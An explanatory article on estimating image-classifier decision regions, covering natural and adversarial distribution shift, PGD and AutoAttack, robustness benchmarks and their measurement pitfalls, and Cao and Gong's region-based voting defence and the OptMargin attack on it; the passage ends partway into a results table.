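# Estimating classifier decision regions to improve robustness to distribution shift

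## Decision regions and the two kinds of distribution shift

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. This divides the space of possible inputs into decision regions, one for each label. Anyone with a trained classifier can probe the region around an input by repeatedly changing the input slightly and recording where the label changes. Researchers use these probes to correct doubtful predictions, flag inputs that are unfamiliar or have been altered to fool the classifier, and estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data.

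The practical reason for estimating decision regions is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. A model that does well on test images resembling its training images may do much worse on blurred, rotated or oddly framed ones, and an attacker can make it fail with changes too small to see. Large recent models still have this problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six industry-scale image models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers that relied on the models' outputs.

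### From an input to a label

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification* (Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues, 2022) writes a classifier as a function N that takes such a point x and returns C raw scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these numbers is the classifier's confidence, f(x), and its class is the label, F(x).

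A classifier's confidence is a weak guide to whether its label is right. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion et al., 2020) notes that a network usually has high confidence on the images it misclassifies as well as on those it classifies correctly. Much of the interest in decision regions comes from the hope that an input's position within its region provides information that the confidence score does not.

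Schwinn and colleagues define the decision region of class i as the set of all inputs that the classifier F labels i, M_i = {x : F(x) = i}. This set may have several separate pieces. The local decision region of an input is the connected piece that contains it, which includes every point that a continuous path can reach from the input without the label changing. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. Mickisch and colleagues define it as the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score.

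Schwinn and colleagues picture a misclassified point as lying in a small local region of the wrong label, an island surrounded by the much larger region of the right one. The evidence so far leans against real image classifiers containing many such islands. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) tested this with an algorithm that looks for a path between two images with the same label without leaving that label's region. It tries a straight line first, and wherever the line leaves the region, it moves the midpoint back in and tries again. For several deep networks, the algorithm often found such a path.

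Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, went further and looked for holes in these regions. They took six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 labels. For each classifier and label, they drew a closed loop through four images that the classifier gave that label, then tried to fill the loop with a surface that stayed inside the decision region. They succeeded on all 6,000 loops. In a test on an artificial region with a known hole, the procedure detected the hole when its radius was at least half a grey level per pixel, but missed holes half that size. The loops ran through ordinary validation images, not shifted or attacked ones.

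If each region is one connected piece, the local decision region in the strict sense is the whole region, and the apparent island in the picture is joined to the rest of it. This weakens the methods less than one might expect, because in practice a probe measures only the part of the region within a short distance of the input, and that part can be narrow whether or not it connects to the rest farther away.

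### Measuring distance

Two measures of distance are standard. The L2 norm of a change is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single coordinate. The ball of radius ε around an input x contains every point whose distance from x is at most ε. It is round under the L2 norm and a cube under L-infinity. When an attack or a search has to stay inside such a ball, ε is called its perturbation budget.

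L-infinity and L2 budgets are not interchangeable. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. For an image with 3,072 dimensions, the allowed changes form a cube centred on the original image. The cube's corners are at an L2 distance of about 1.74 from the original, while the centres of its faces are only 0.03 away.

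For a classifier with two classes and a linear score w·x + b, the boundary is a flat surface, and the L2 distance from an input x to it is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and the length of w is 5, so the distance is 1. The nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2). The L-infinity distance is the absolute score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 5/7 here, or about 0.71. Lowering both coordinates of x by that amount brings the score to zero.

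With more than two classes, there is one such surface for each label other than the predicted one. The distance to each surface is the gap between the predicted class's score and the other class's score, divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The nearest surface therefore does not always belong to the class with the second-highest score, since the gap to a much lower-scoring class may close faster as the input moves.

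Deep networks have curved boundaries and no such formula. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, uses the formula above to move to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from there until the label changes. The resulting change to the input is usually very small, but the paper gives no guarantee that it is the smallest.

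Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites this result and adds that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding the size of the smallest input change that alters the classification, even to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons.

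A search for label-changing inputs can give only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Any altered input with a different label proves that the boundary is no farther away than that input, and *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) bases its measurements on this fact. How loose the bound is depends on the search. For the image classifier GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found label-changing perturbations that averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, while a cruder one-step method needed 4.7%. The two figures come from slightly different procedures, but that difference is unlikely to explain a roughly twenty-five-fold gap. A weak search makes a region look wider than it is, so a defence that relies on the measured width relies on an overestimate.

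### Natural shift and adversarial shift

Natural shift is shift that nobody optimised against the model. It includes corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression; rotations and translations; renditions of familiar objects as cartoons or graffiti; and unaltered photographs that are hard to classify. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the last kind, in which classifiers labelled a swimming American alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel, with the label changing from frame to frame. Hendrycks and colleagues collected such images by discarding every photograph that a standard network, ResNet-50, classified correctly, so the images were partly selected against a model. But nobody altered the pixels, and networks that were not used in the selection also fail on the images. Schwinn and colleagues therefore count them among real-world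 shifts.

Papers differ in what they call "natural" shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reserve the term for datasets of unmodified images and class blur, noise and attacks as "synthetic". A method that improves accuracy on blurred images therefore improves natural robustness in the broad sense but synthetic robustness in theirs, so readers comparing results across papers have to check which sense applies.

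Adversarial shift consists of small input changes chosen to cause errors. In the opening example of the DeepFool paper, a network labels a photograph "whale", then labels it "turtle" after the algorithm adds a faint pattern, though the two pictures look alike to a person. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already produced this effect in a single step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed GoogLeNet's label for an image by moving every pixel value by .007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

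A natural shift moves an input in a direction that has no particular relation to the decision boundary, while an attacker searches for a direction in which the boundary is close. Accuracy under natural shift is therefore an average over a collection of altered inputs, while accuracy under attack depends on the worst input within the budget, or at least the worst one found.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

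The usual tool for finding bad inputs is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard. It relies on the loss, the number that training tries to reduce and that grows as the classifier's output moves away from a given label. PGD has three steps:

1. Start at the input, or at a random point in the ball around it.
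2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the loss responds to each pixel value, and move every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the new point lies outside the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside. Then repeat from step 2.

For the L-infinity ball, the update is x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))), where y is the label and Π projects the result back into the ball.

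This attack is untargeted, meaning that it moves the input away from its label and toward any other. A targeted attack moves the input to lower the loss for a chosen label. Both kinds can also be used to measure decision regions. Untargeted PGD searches for the weakest point of the region near an input, and targeted PGD searches for the strongest nearby point of another label's region. Decision Region Quantification combines the two. PGD is also still used against current systems. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies the untargeted version to the image input of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures.

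The loss has many local peaks, and PGD can get stuck on one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They allowed that there might be isolated higher peaks that such methods do not find.

Adversarial training trains the model on attacked versions of the training images instead of the originals. This amounts to solving a min-max problem, namely choosing the model's parameters θ to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against an iterative attack with full access to the network.

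Adversarial training changes the decision regions. Mickisch and colleagues tracked the estimated distance from images to the boundary while networks learned to classify small pictures of clothing. Under standard training, the distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then shrank, even late in training when accuracy was already good. When PGD images replaced half of each training batch, the distance stayed comparatively high. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) confirm the greater distance on CIFAR-10 and find that adversarial training also flattens the boundary. It affected distance and curvature much more than the choice of architecture did.

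### Two ways to probe a region, and the assumption behind them

One can probe a decision region by random sampling or by optimisation. Sampling draws many random points around the input and counts the labels the classifier assigns to them. This estimates each label's share of the neighbourhood and requires only the classifier's predicted labels. Optimisation methods, such as PGD and DeepFool, follow gradients towards the nearest boundary point or the worst-case point nearby, and estimate the distance to the boundary.

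In high dimensions, random and adversarial perturbations can give very different impressions of the same decision region. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at an L2 distance of 1 from an image with 3,072 coordinates. A random step of length 1 typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about 1/55 of that distance, since the square root of 3,072 is roughly 55. Random steps would need a length of about 55 to cross the boundary regularly. Random sampling can therefore find no change of class around an image even when there is an adversarial example nearby. Mickisch and colleagues describe the boundary as close in a "few" directions and farther away in most.

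The directions that lead to a nearby boundary are few only relative to the total number of directions. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on through 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and it mostly stayed small between the chosen directions too. This counts against the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets or sharp spikes of the boundary, and it means a defence cannot realistically remove them one direction at a time.

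Researchers use the resulting measurements in three ways. They can correct a label by comparing the regions of several candidate labels near the input and choosing the label whose region is most stable. They can flag an input as suspect when the boundary around it looks unusual. They can also average the measurements over a batch of unlabelled inputs to predict the model's accuracy on that batch. None of these uses requires changing the classifier, but they all add computation at prediction time.

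Most of these methods assume that correctly classified, familiar inputs lie in wider or more stable regions than shifted ones do. Schwinn and colleagues state this assumption for their own method and cite earlier work indicating that it holds for adversarially trained models. Some direct measurements are consistent with it. Mickisch and colleagues found that, under both standard and adversarial training, wrongly classified images lie much closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones. In *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022) compared two groups of 1,000 correctly classified test images and found that those sharing a region with at least one training image withstood attacks better. But their regions are much finer than label regions, because two images share one only if every neuron in the network's next-to-last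 layer has the same sign for both.

These findings do not quite establish the assumption in the form the methods need. Both studies used ordinary test images from small benchmarks, not blurred or rotated ones, and a difference in averages allows many individual exceptions. An attacker can also create exceptions on purpose by pushing an input well past the decision boundary, where it may land in a wide, stable part of the wrong region. When Schwinn and colleagues tested their own defence, they let the attacks continue past the boundary to produce confident errors.

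## How accuracy under each kind of shift is measured

Researchers measure accuracy under natural shift by running a classifier on a fixed collection of altered or unusual images. For adversarial shift, they attack each model separately, because each has its own weak points, and count the predictions that remain correct. Adversarial accuracy is much easier to measure incorrectly, and mistakes usually make a defence look better than it is.

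### Corrupted images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, so every photograph appears in 75 altered versions. CIFAR-10-C is a smaller version made from CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model performs on corruptions that were not in its training data.

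Papers summarise the results in two ways. Mean accuracy is the plain average over all corruptions and severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) compares a model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each corruption c, one adds up the model's error rates E over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (E^AlexNet_{1,c} + … + E^AlexNet_{5,c})

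The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. For instance, fog often hides an object more than a brightness change does.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate gives more weight to improvements on corruptions where AlexNet made fewer errors. Suppose there were only two corruptions, and AlexNet misclassified 90% of the noisy images and 45% of the brightened ones. A model with error rates of 60% and 30% has a ratio of 0.67 on both, so its mCE is 67. A second model with error rates of 69% and 21% has the same mean accuracy, 55%, but its ratios are 0.77 and 0.47, so its mCE is 62.

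An mCE can also make a classifier seem more accurate than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, and the tables published with its software give a standard ResNet-50 a mean accuracy of only 39.5% on ImageNet-C.

Most of ResNet-50's advantage over AlexNet on corrupted images comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. In the same tables, corruption lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 37 points, from 76.7% to 39.5%, and AlexNet's by 35 points, from 56.2% to 21.1%. To measure this loss, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. They found almost no improvement on this measure from AlexNet to ResNet. The "effective robustness" of Taori and colleagues also corrects for clean accuracy.

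Details of image handling can also affect results. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that papers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. RobustBench used to resize and crop ImageNet-C images that were already the right size. When Croce and colleagues fixed this in May 2022, the top two entries changed places.

An average over corruptions can hide large differences between them. Croce and colleagues ran four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog. The standard model classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across CIFAR-10-C, so the average is a misleading guide to choosing a model for use in fog. Averaging over severities can also hide differences, since a model that fails only at the highest severity can have the same average as one whose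 accuracy declines steadily.

### Unusual photographs, renditions and rotations

ImageNet-A is Hendrycks and colleagues' collection of 7,500 photographs, from 200 ImageNet classes, that a ResNet-50 misclassified. That ResNet-50 scores close to zero by construction, so its score is of little use for comparing it with other models. Other models' scores partly reflect how much their mistakes overlap with the ResNet-50's.

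ImageNet-R (R for renditions) contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and other depictions, also from 200 classes. It tests whether a classifier still recognises an object without the usual textures and colours of a photograph. Average accuracy depends on how many images of each style the collectors found, so a model can fail on a rare style, such as embroidery, and barely lower its score. For both sets, a fair comparison with ordinary ImageNet accuracy has to use only that set's 200 classes.

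Random rotations and translations need no stored dataset. The tester draws an angle and an offset for each image from a chosen range, applies them and records the accuracy. Results from two papers are comparable only if the ranges match, and the average accuracy doesn't show which angles a model fails at. If the tester instead tries many angles and keeps the worst one for each image, the test becomes adversarial.

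### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the fraction of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change:

RA(ε) = (1/n) · #{i : F(x_i + δ) = y_i for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

Here n is the number of test images, y_i is the correct label of image x_i, and # counts the images that meet the condition. Leaving an image unchanged (δ = 0) is always allowed, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

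Testers can't try every δ, so they run an attack. A weak attack can miss errors, so the share of images still classified correctly is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Similarly, a search gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Certification methods, which prove that no allowed change alters the label, give a lower bound. Croce and colleagues leave these methods out of their benchmark because they often underestimate robustness significantly.

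Combining attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, because an image counts as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose a model correctly classifies ten unaltered images, and each of two attacks makes it misclassify four of them. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. If only two images are misclassified under both attacks, then six are misclassified under at least one, and the measured robust accuracy is 40%. Averaging the two results would still give 60%, which is too high.

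### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, applies this rule with four attacks in a fixed order:

1. PGD with automatic step sizes, using cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
2. The same method with a loss based on gaps between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change this loss, which helps because very large or very small logits can make weak attacks fail.
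3. FAB, a targeted attack that looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues with 50 CIFAR-10 images, an adversarially trained model classified 46 correctly before any attack. The first attack caused errors on 19 of these and the second on one more, which left 26 correct, an accuracy of 52%. A simple PGD attack on the same images had left accuracy at 58%.

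RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models with fixed perturbation budgets, which for L-infinity are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. RobustBench's maintainers also invite outside attacks, because they aim to list the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy, which may be lower than AutoAttack's figure.

The benchmark accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop at prediction time. Attacking a model with such a loop requires computing gradients through all its steps, which Croce and colleagues describe as very difficult or extremely demanding computationally. A standard attack may therefore fail even though the model is not robust, and they knew of no standard attack that works well across such defences.

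These rules exclude many of the methods that probe decision regions, including Decision Region Quantification, which optimises at prediction time, and voting over random points, which randomises the prediction. The robust accuracies reported for these methods come from attacks that the methods' inventors or later critics chose, so the figures are only as reliable as those attacks.

### Obfuscated gradients and adaptive attacks

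A defence has obfuscated gradients when its gradients do little to help an attacker find nearby adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The decision boundary may still be about as close to the image as it was without rounding. Long optimisation loops can have a similar effect because gradients may vanish or explode over many iterations, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*.

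Attackers have ways around this. For the rounding defence, they can run the real defence forwards but, when computing the gradient, pretend that the rounding step leaves its input unchanged. For a randomised defence, they run the model m times on the same input and average the gradients:

g = (1/m) · Σ_j ∇L(f_{r_j}(x), y)

where r_j stands for the random choices in run j. The average shows which direction raises the loss for most random choices, but each attack step now costs m times as much. Some defences already take hundreds of times as long as an ordinary prediction, so a thorough attack on them can be very expensive.

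An adaptive attack uses a loss and a procedure chosen to defeat a particular defence, based on how that defence works. Designing one takes time, and there is no general method for doing it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues used adaptive attacks on nine defences that optimise at prediction time and found that all nine were less robust than originally reported.

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robust accuracy even when the model meets RobustBench's rules. One sign of this is that a gradient-free attack succeeds where gradient-based attacks have failed, even though it has less information. Croce and colleagues saw this with a model whose paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and running its gradient-free attack, Square Attack, with 30 random restarts instead of one lowered the figure to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result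 of the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points.

### Testing the attack with planted examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a direct check on whether an attack is strong enough. They modify the defended model so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then see whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

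1. Sample random points well inside the ε-ball around the image, and other points on the ball's surface.
2. Pass all of them through the original network except for its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes that separates the inner points from the surface points without error.
4. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the clean image.

Every sampled surface point is within the budget and is labeled differently from the clean image, so a good attack should succeed almost every time. Zimmermann and colleagues require success on 95% of the images. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack. If random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative.

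Zimmermann and colleagues examined 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed this test for 11 of them. For one defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

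A sound evaluation must pass the test, but passing does not prove that an evaluation is sound. One of the two evaluations that passed had given a working attack the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so the attack corrected the model's mistake on some misclassified images. The test could not catch this error because the two labels always agree in the modified model. The test also has to be changed for classifiers without an ordinary last layer, which may be impossible for some designs.

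### A defence with dummy classes

An attack can also fail because it has the wrong goal. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied defences that give every real class a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of ten. Training pushes an attacked picture of a cat towards "dummy cat", which the defence counts as "cat" at prediction time.

AutoAttack works by pushing the score for "cat" below the highest other score. The easiest way to do this is often to raise the score for "dummy cat", which leaves the final answer correct. The classifier makes a real error only if a third class beats both. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote a loss that attacks both scores together and puts more weight on whichever is currently higher. For one leading defence that uses dummy classes, AutoAttack measured 58.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations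 of up to 8/255. The new attack reduced this to 32.01% with 100 steps and 29.52% with 1,000, although AutoAttack uses 4,900.

This design does not require randomness or an optimisation loop, so RobustBench's exclusions do not rule out this kind of overestimate. The planted-example test could also miss it, because the basic form of the test replaces the last layer, which contains the dummy classes.

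### Current results

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models on RobustBench's L-infinity list for CIFAR-10, the newest from 2024. A version of MeanSparse, which dampens small variations in a trained network's internal features, has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack alone, at 75.28%. In the tables from Croce and colleagues, the same model scores 73.10%, apparently because another attack was more effective, and ranks second. MeanSparse also ranks first on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under AutoAttack alone, but on neither in those tables.

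The table below shows the leading entries according to Croce and colleagues, with a standardly trained model for comparison.

| Test | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's accuracy under shift | Standard model under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 0.00% |
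| CIFAR-10-C | 96.56% | 92.78% | 73.46% |
| ImageNet-C | 81.38% | 67.55% | 39.48% |

CIFAR-100 is harder, with leading scores of 42.66% under L-infinity attack and 71.08% on corrupted images. The corruption lists have no entry newer than 2022, so current image models can probably do better than the lists show.

Classifiers that are robust to attack are still less accurate on clean data than ordinary ones. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of models on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity list averages 12 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%. The average gap is about 8 points when they are compared with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture.

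### Why the two numbers are not on one scale

One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in these tables has a mean accuracy of 82.8% on CIFAR-10-C and a robust accuracy of 66.6%. The 16-point gap depends on the attack budget ε, so it does not measure how much harder attacks are than corruptions. CIFAR-10-C accuracy is an average over a fixed set of images used for every model. Robust accuracy would equal the model's clean accuracy of 92.2% at ε = 0 and fall towards zero as ε grew. The usual budget of 8/255 is a convention, and a better attack could lower robust accuracy even at that budget.

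The two measures also treat occasional failures differently. If a model correctly classifies 74 of the 75 corrupted versions of a photograph, its mean accuracy on that photograph is 98.7%. If an attacker could choose among the same 75 versions, the model's accuracy on that photograph would be 0%. A five-point gain on corrupted images therefore does not cancel out a five-point loss under attack.

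## Region-based classification: a vote over a cube around the input

One simple way to use a decision region at prediction time is to sample points around the input, classify each one and return the most common label. Cao and Gong (2017) proposed this as a defence in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. Their method resisted several of the strongest attacks of its time, but a year later an attack designed to defeat it reduced the method's accuracy to nearly zero.

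### What Cao and Gong measured

Cao and Gong began with MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the attacks that Carlini and Wagner had recently published. A Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest change that makes a classifier give an image a chosen wrong label. Its three versions measure the change by its L2 norm, L-infinity norm or L0 norm (the number of pixels changed).

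Cao and Gong picked one test image of a 0 at random and used each version to turn it into each of the other nine digits. Around the original and each of the 27 attacked images, they drew 10,000 random points from the cube

B(x, r) = {y : |y_j − x_j| ≤ r and 0 ≤ y_j ≤ 1 for every pixel j}

with r = 0.3. This is the L-infinity ball of radius r, cut off where a pixel would become darker than black or brighter than white.

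The classifier assigned the label 0 to almost all the points around the original image. It also assigned 0 to a majority of the points around most of the attacked images, even though it gave the attacked images themselves other labels. Cao and Gong concluded that attacked images lie close to the decision boundary and that the right label can be recovered from the points around them. One digit is weak evidence for this, but their later tests on 100 images per dataset mostly supported it for these attacks.

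Closeness to the boundary can't fully explain why the vote corrects attacked images. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes and an attacked image lies just past it. Each point in the cube around the image can be paired with the point directly opposite it through the centre. Since the centre is on the wrong side of the boundary, at least one point of each pair is too. The wrong label therefore gets at least half the votes, however close the boundary is. If we ignore the cut-off of pixel values at black and white, the vote can correct the label only if the boundary curves around the attacked image, so that most directions lead back to the right region.

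*The Odds are Odd* (2019) also found that closeness to the nearest boundary does not by itself distinguish attacked images from natural ones. Natural images were slightly closer, at an average L2 distance of 0.27, compared with 0.37 for attacked images. The vote depends on how many directions lead across the boundary within a short distance.

### The vote and the choice of radius

Ideally, a region-based classifier would return the label whose decision region fills the largest part of the cube. Nobody can compute these volumes exactly for a deep network, so Cao and Gong estimate them:

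1. Draw m points uniformly at random from the cube around the input.
2. Classify each point with the ordinary classifier.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

They used m = 1,000 points, which is enough unless the vote is very close. If the right label fills 55% of the cube and one other label fills the rest, a vote of 1,000 points is wrong less than once in a thousand tries. A vote of 100 points would be wrong about one time in six.

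The radius is harder to choose because a small cube around an attacked image may lie entirely inside the wrong region, while a large cube around a clean image may take in too much of other regions. Cao and Gong increase r from 0 in steps of 0.01 as long as the vote is at least as accurate as the ordinary classifier on 5,000 held-out clean images. They keep the largest radius that passes because a larger cube forces an attacker to push the image farther past the boundary. They did not tune the radius on attacked images, since a defender may not know which attack to expect.

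This procedure gave a radius r of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 (about five of the 255 brightness steps) for CIFAR-10. A typical point sampled from the cube is at an L2 distance of about r·√(n/3) from the centre, where n is the number of pixel values. This distance is 4.8 for MNIST and 0.64 for CIFAR-10, well above the 2.0 and 0.19 that the L2 version of the targeted CW attack moved images on average.

On the clean test sets, the vote had the same accuracy as the ordinary classifier, 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, so it corrected about as many mistakes as it introduced. Cao and Gong did not test it on blurred, rotated or otherwise naturally shifted images, so their results give no reason to expect an improvement there.

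### Results against existing attacks

The vote has obfuscated gradients, so Cao and Gong attacked the ordinary classifier and then tested whether the resulting images also fooled the vote. For each dataset, they used 100 test images that the ordinary classifier had labelled correctly, and attacked each image towards each of the nine wrong labels. They counted an untargeted attack on an image as successful if any of these attempts produced a wrong label.

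The table shows how often the attacks fooled the vote. Every CW attack fooled the ordinary classifier 100% of the time.

| Attack | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, L0 | 19.1% | 95% | 6.3% | 41% |
| CW, L2 | 0.2% | 19% | 2.6% | 16% |
| CW, L-infinity | 0.1% | 12% | 2.7% | 17% |
| One-step gradient attack | 11% | 80% | 50% | 100% |

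Cao and Gong emphasised the targeted results, in which the CW attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. But a targeted attack can fail even when the classifier is wrong. If an attacker tries to turn a 3 into an 8 and the vote returns 5, the attack counts as a failure. So the untargeted results are closer to a measure of robust accuracy.

The crude one-step attack did much better than the CW attacks on CIFAR-10. CW attacks look for the smallest change that works, so they tend to stop just past the boundary, where the vote is most likely to correct the label. Cao and Gong noticed across their experiments that the less an attack had to change an image to fool the ordinary classifier, the less often it fooled the vote. Much of the defence's apparent strength therefore came from attacks stopping close to the boundary.

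Cao and Gong tested two ways of pushing an image farther into the target region. One was the high-confidence version of the CW attack, which continues until the wrong label's logit leads the others by a chosen margin. With a large enough margin it always succeeded, but it needed changes about 70% larger on MNIST and 100% larger on CIFAR-10 than the basic attack on the ordinary classifier. The other was to amplify the change made by a finished attack. This succeeded 64% of the time on MNIST with the change doubled and 85% on CIFAR-10 with the change multiplied by 2.8. Amplifying it further lowered the success rate because images passed through the target region into another one. Cao and Gong point out that some of the amplified digits no longer looked like the original digit to a person, so these rates overstate the attacks' success.

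A further test combined several untargeted L2 attacks and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The combination fooled the vote on every image in both datasets. The average change was 1.58 on MNIST, compared with 1.35 for the ordinary classifier, and 0.19 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.11. The defence therefore forced attackers to make somewhat larger changes, which was one of Cao and Gong's stated goals, but attackers willing to do so could already defeat it.

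Cao and Gong's comparison with adversarial training was also weak. They used DeepFool images for the adversarial training and left out the PGD-based training of Mądry and colleagues, the strongest version at the time, because it lowers clean accuracy.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) lists region-based classification among the forerunners of randomized smoothing, which uses Gaussian noise and has a proven guarantee. These earlier methods had no such proof.

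### An attack that stays wrong under small changes

Cao and Gong suggested that future work look for adversarial examples that withstand random noise. He, Li and Song (2018) did so in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*. Their attack, OptMargin, searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel both the changed image and 19 slightly perturbed copies of it. The copies roughly approximate the cube. An ordinary attack can stop as soon as it crosses the boundary, but OptMargin has to continue until nearby points in many directions are also misclassified.

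He and colleagues measure changes by root-mean-square (RMS) size, the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. They placed the copies at an RMS distance of 0.3 from the image on MNIST and 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10. A typical point in Cao and Gong's cube is about 0.17 away on MNIST and 2.9 brightness steps away on CIFAR-10, so the attack uses larger perturbations than the vote does.

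They tested the vote on 100 images from each dataset, with 100 sampled points per vote and the radii Cao and Gong had chosen. The table gives accuracy for normally trained networks. The CW attack here is the basic L2 version.

| Test images | MNIST, ordinary classifier | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, ordinary classifier | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
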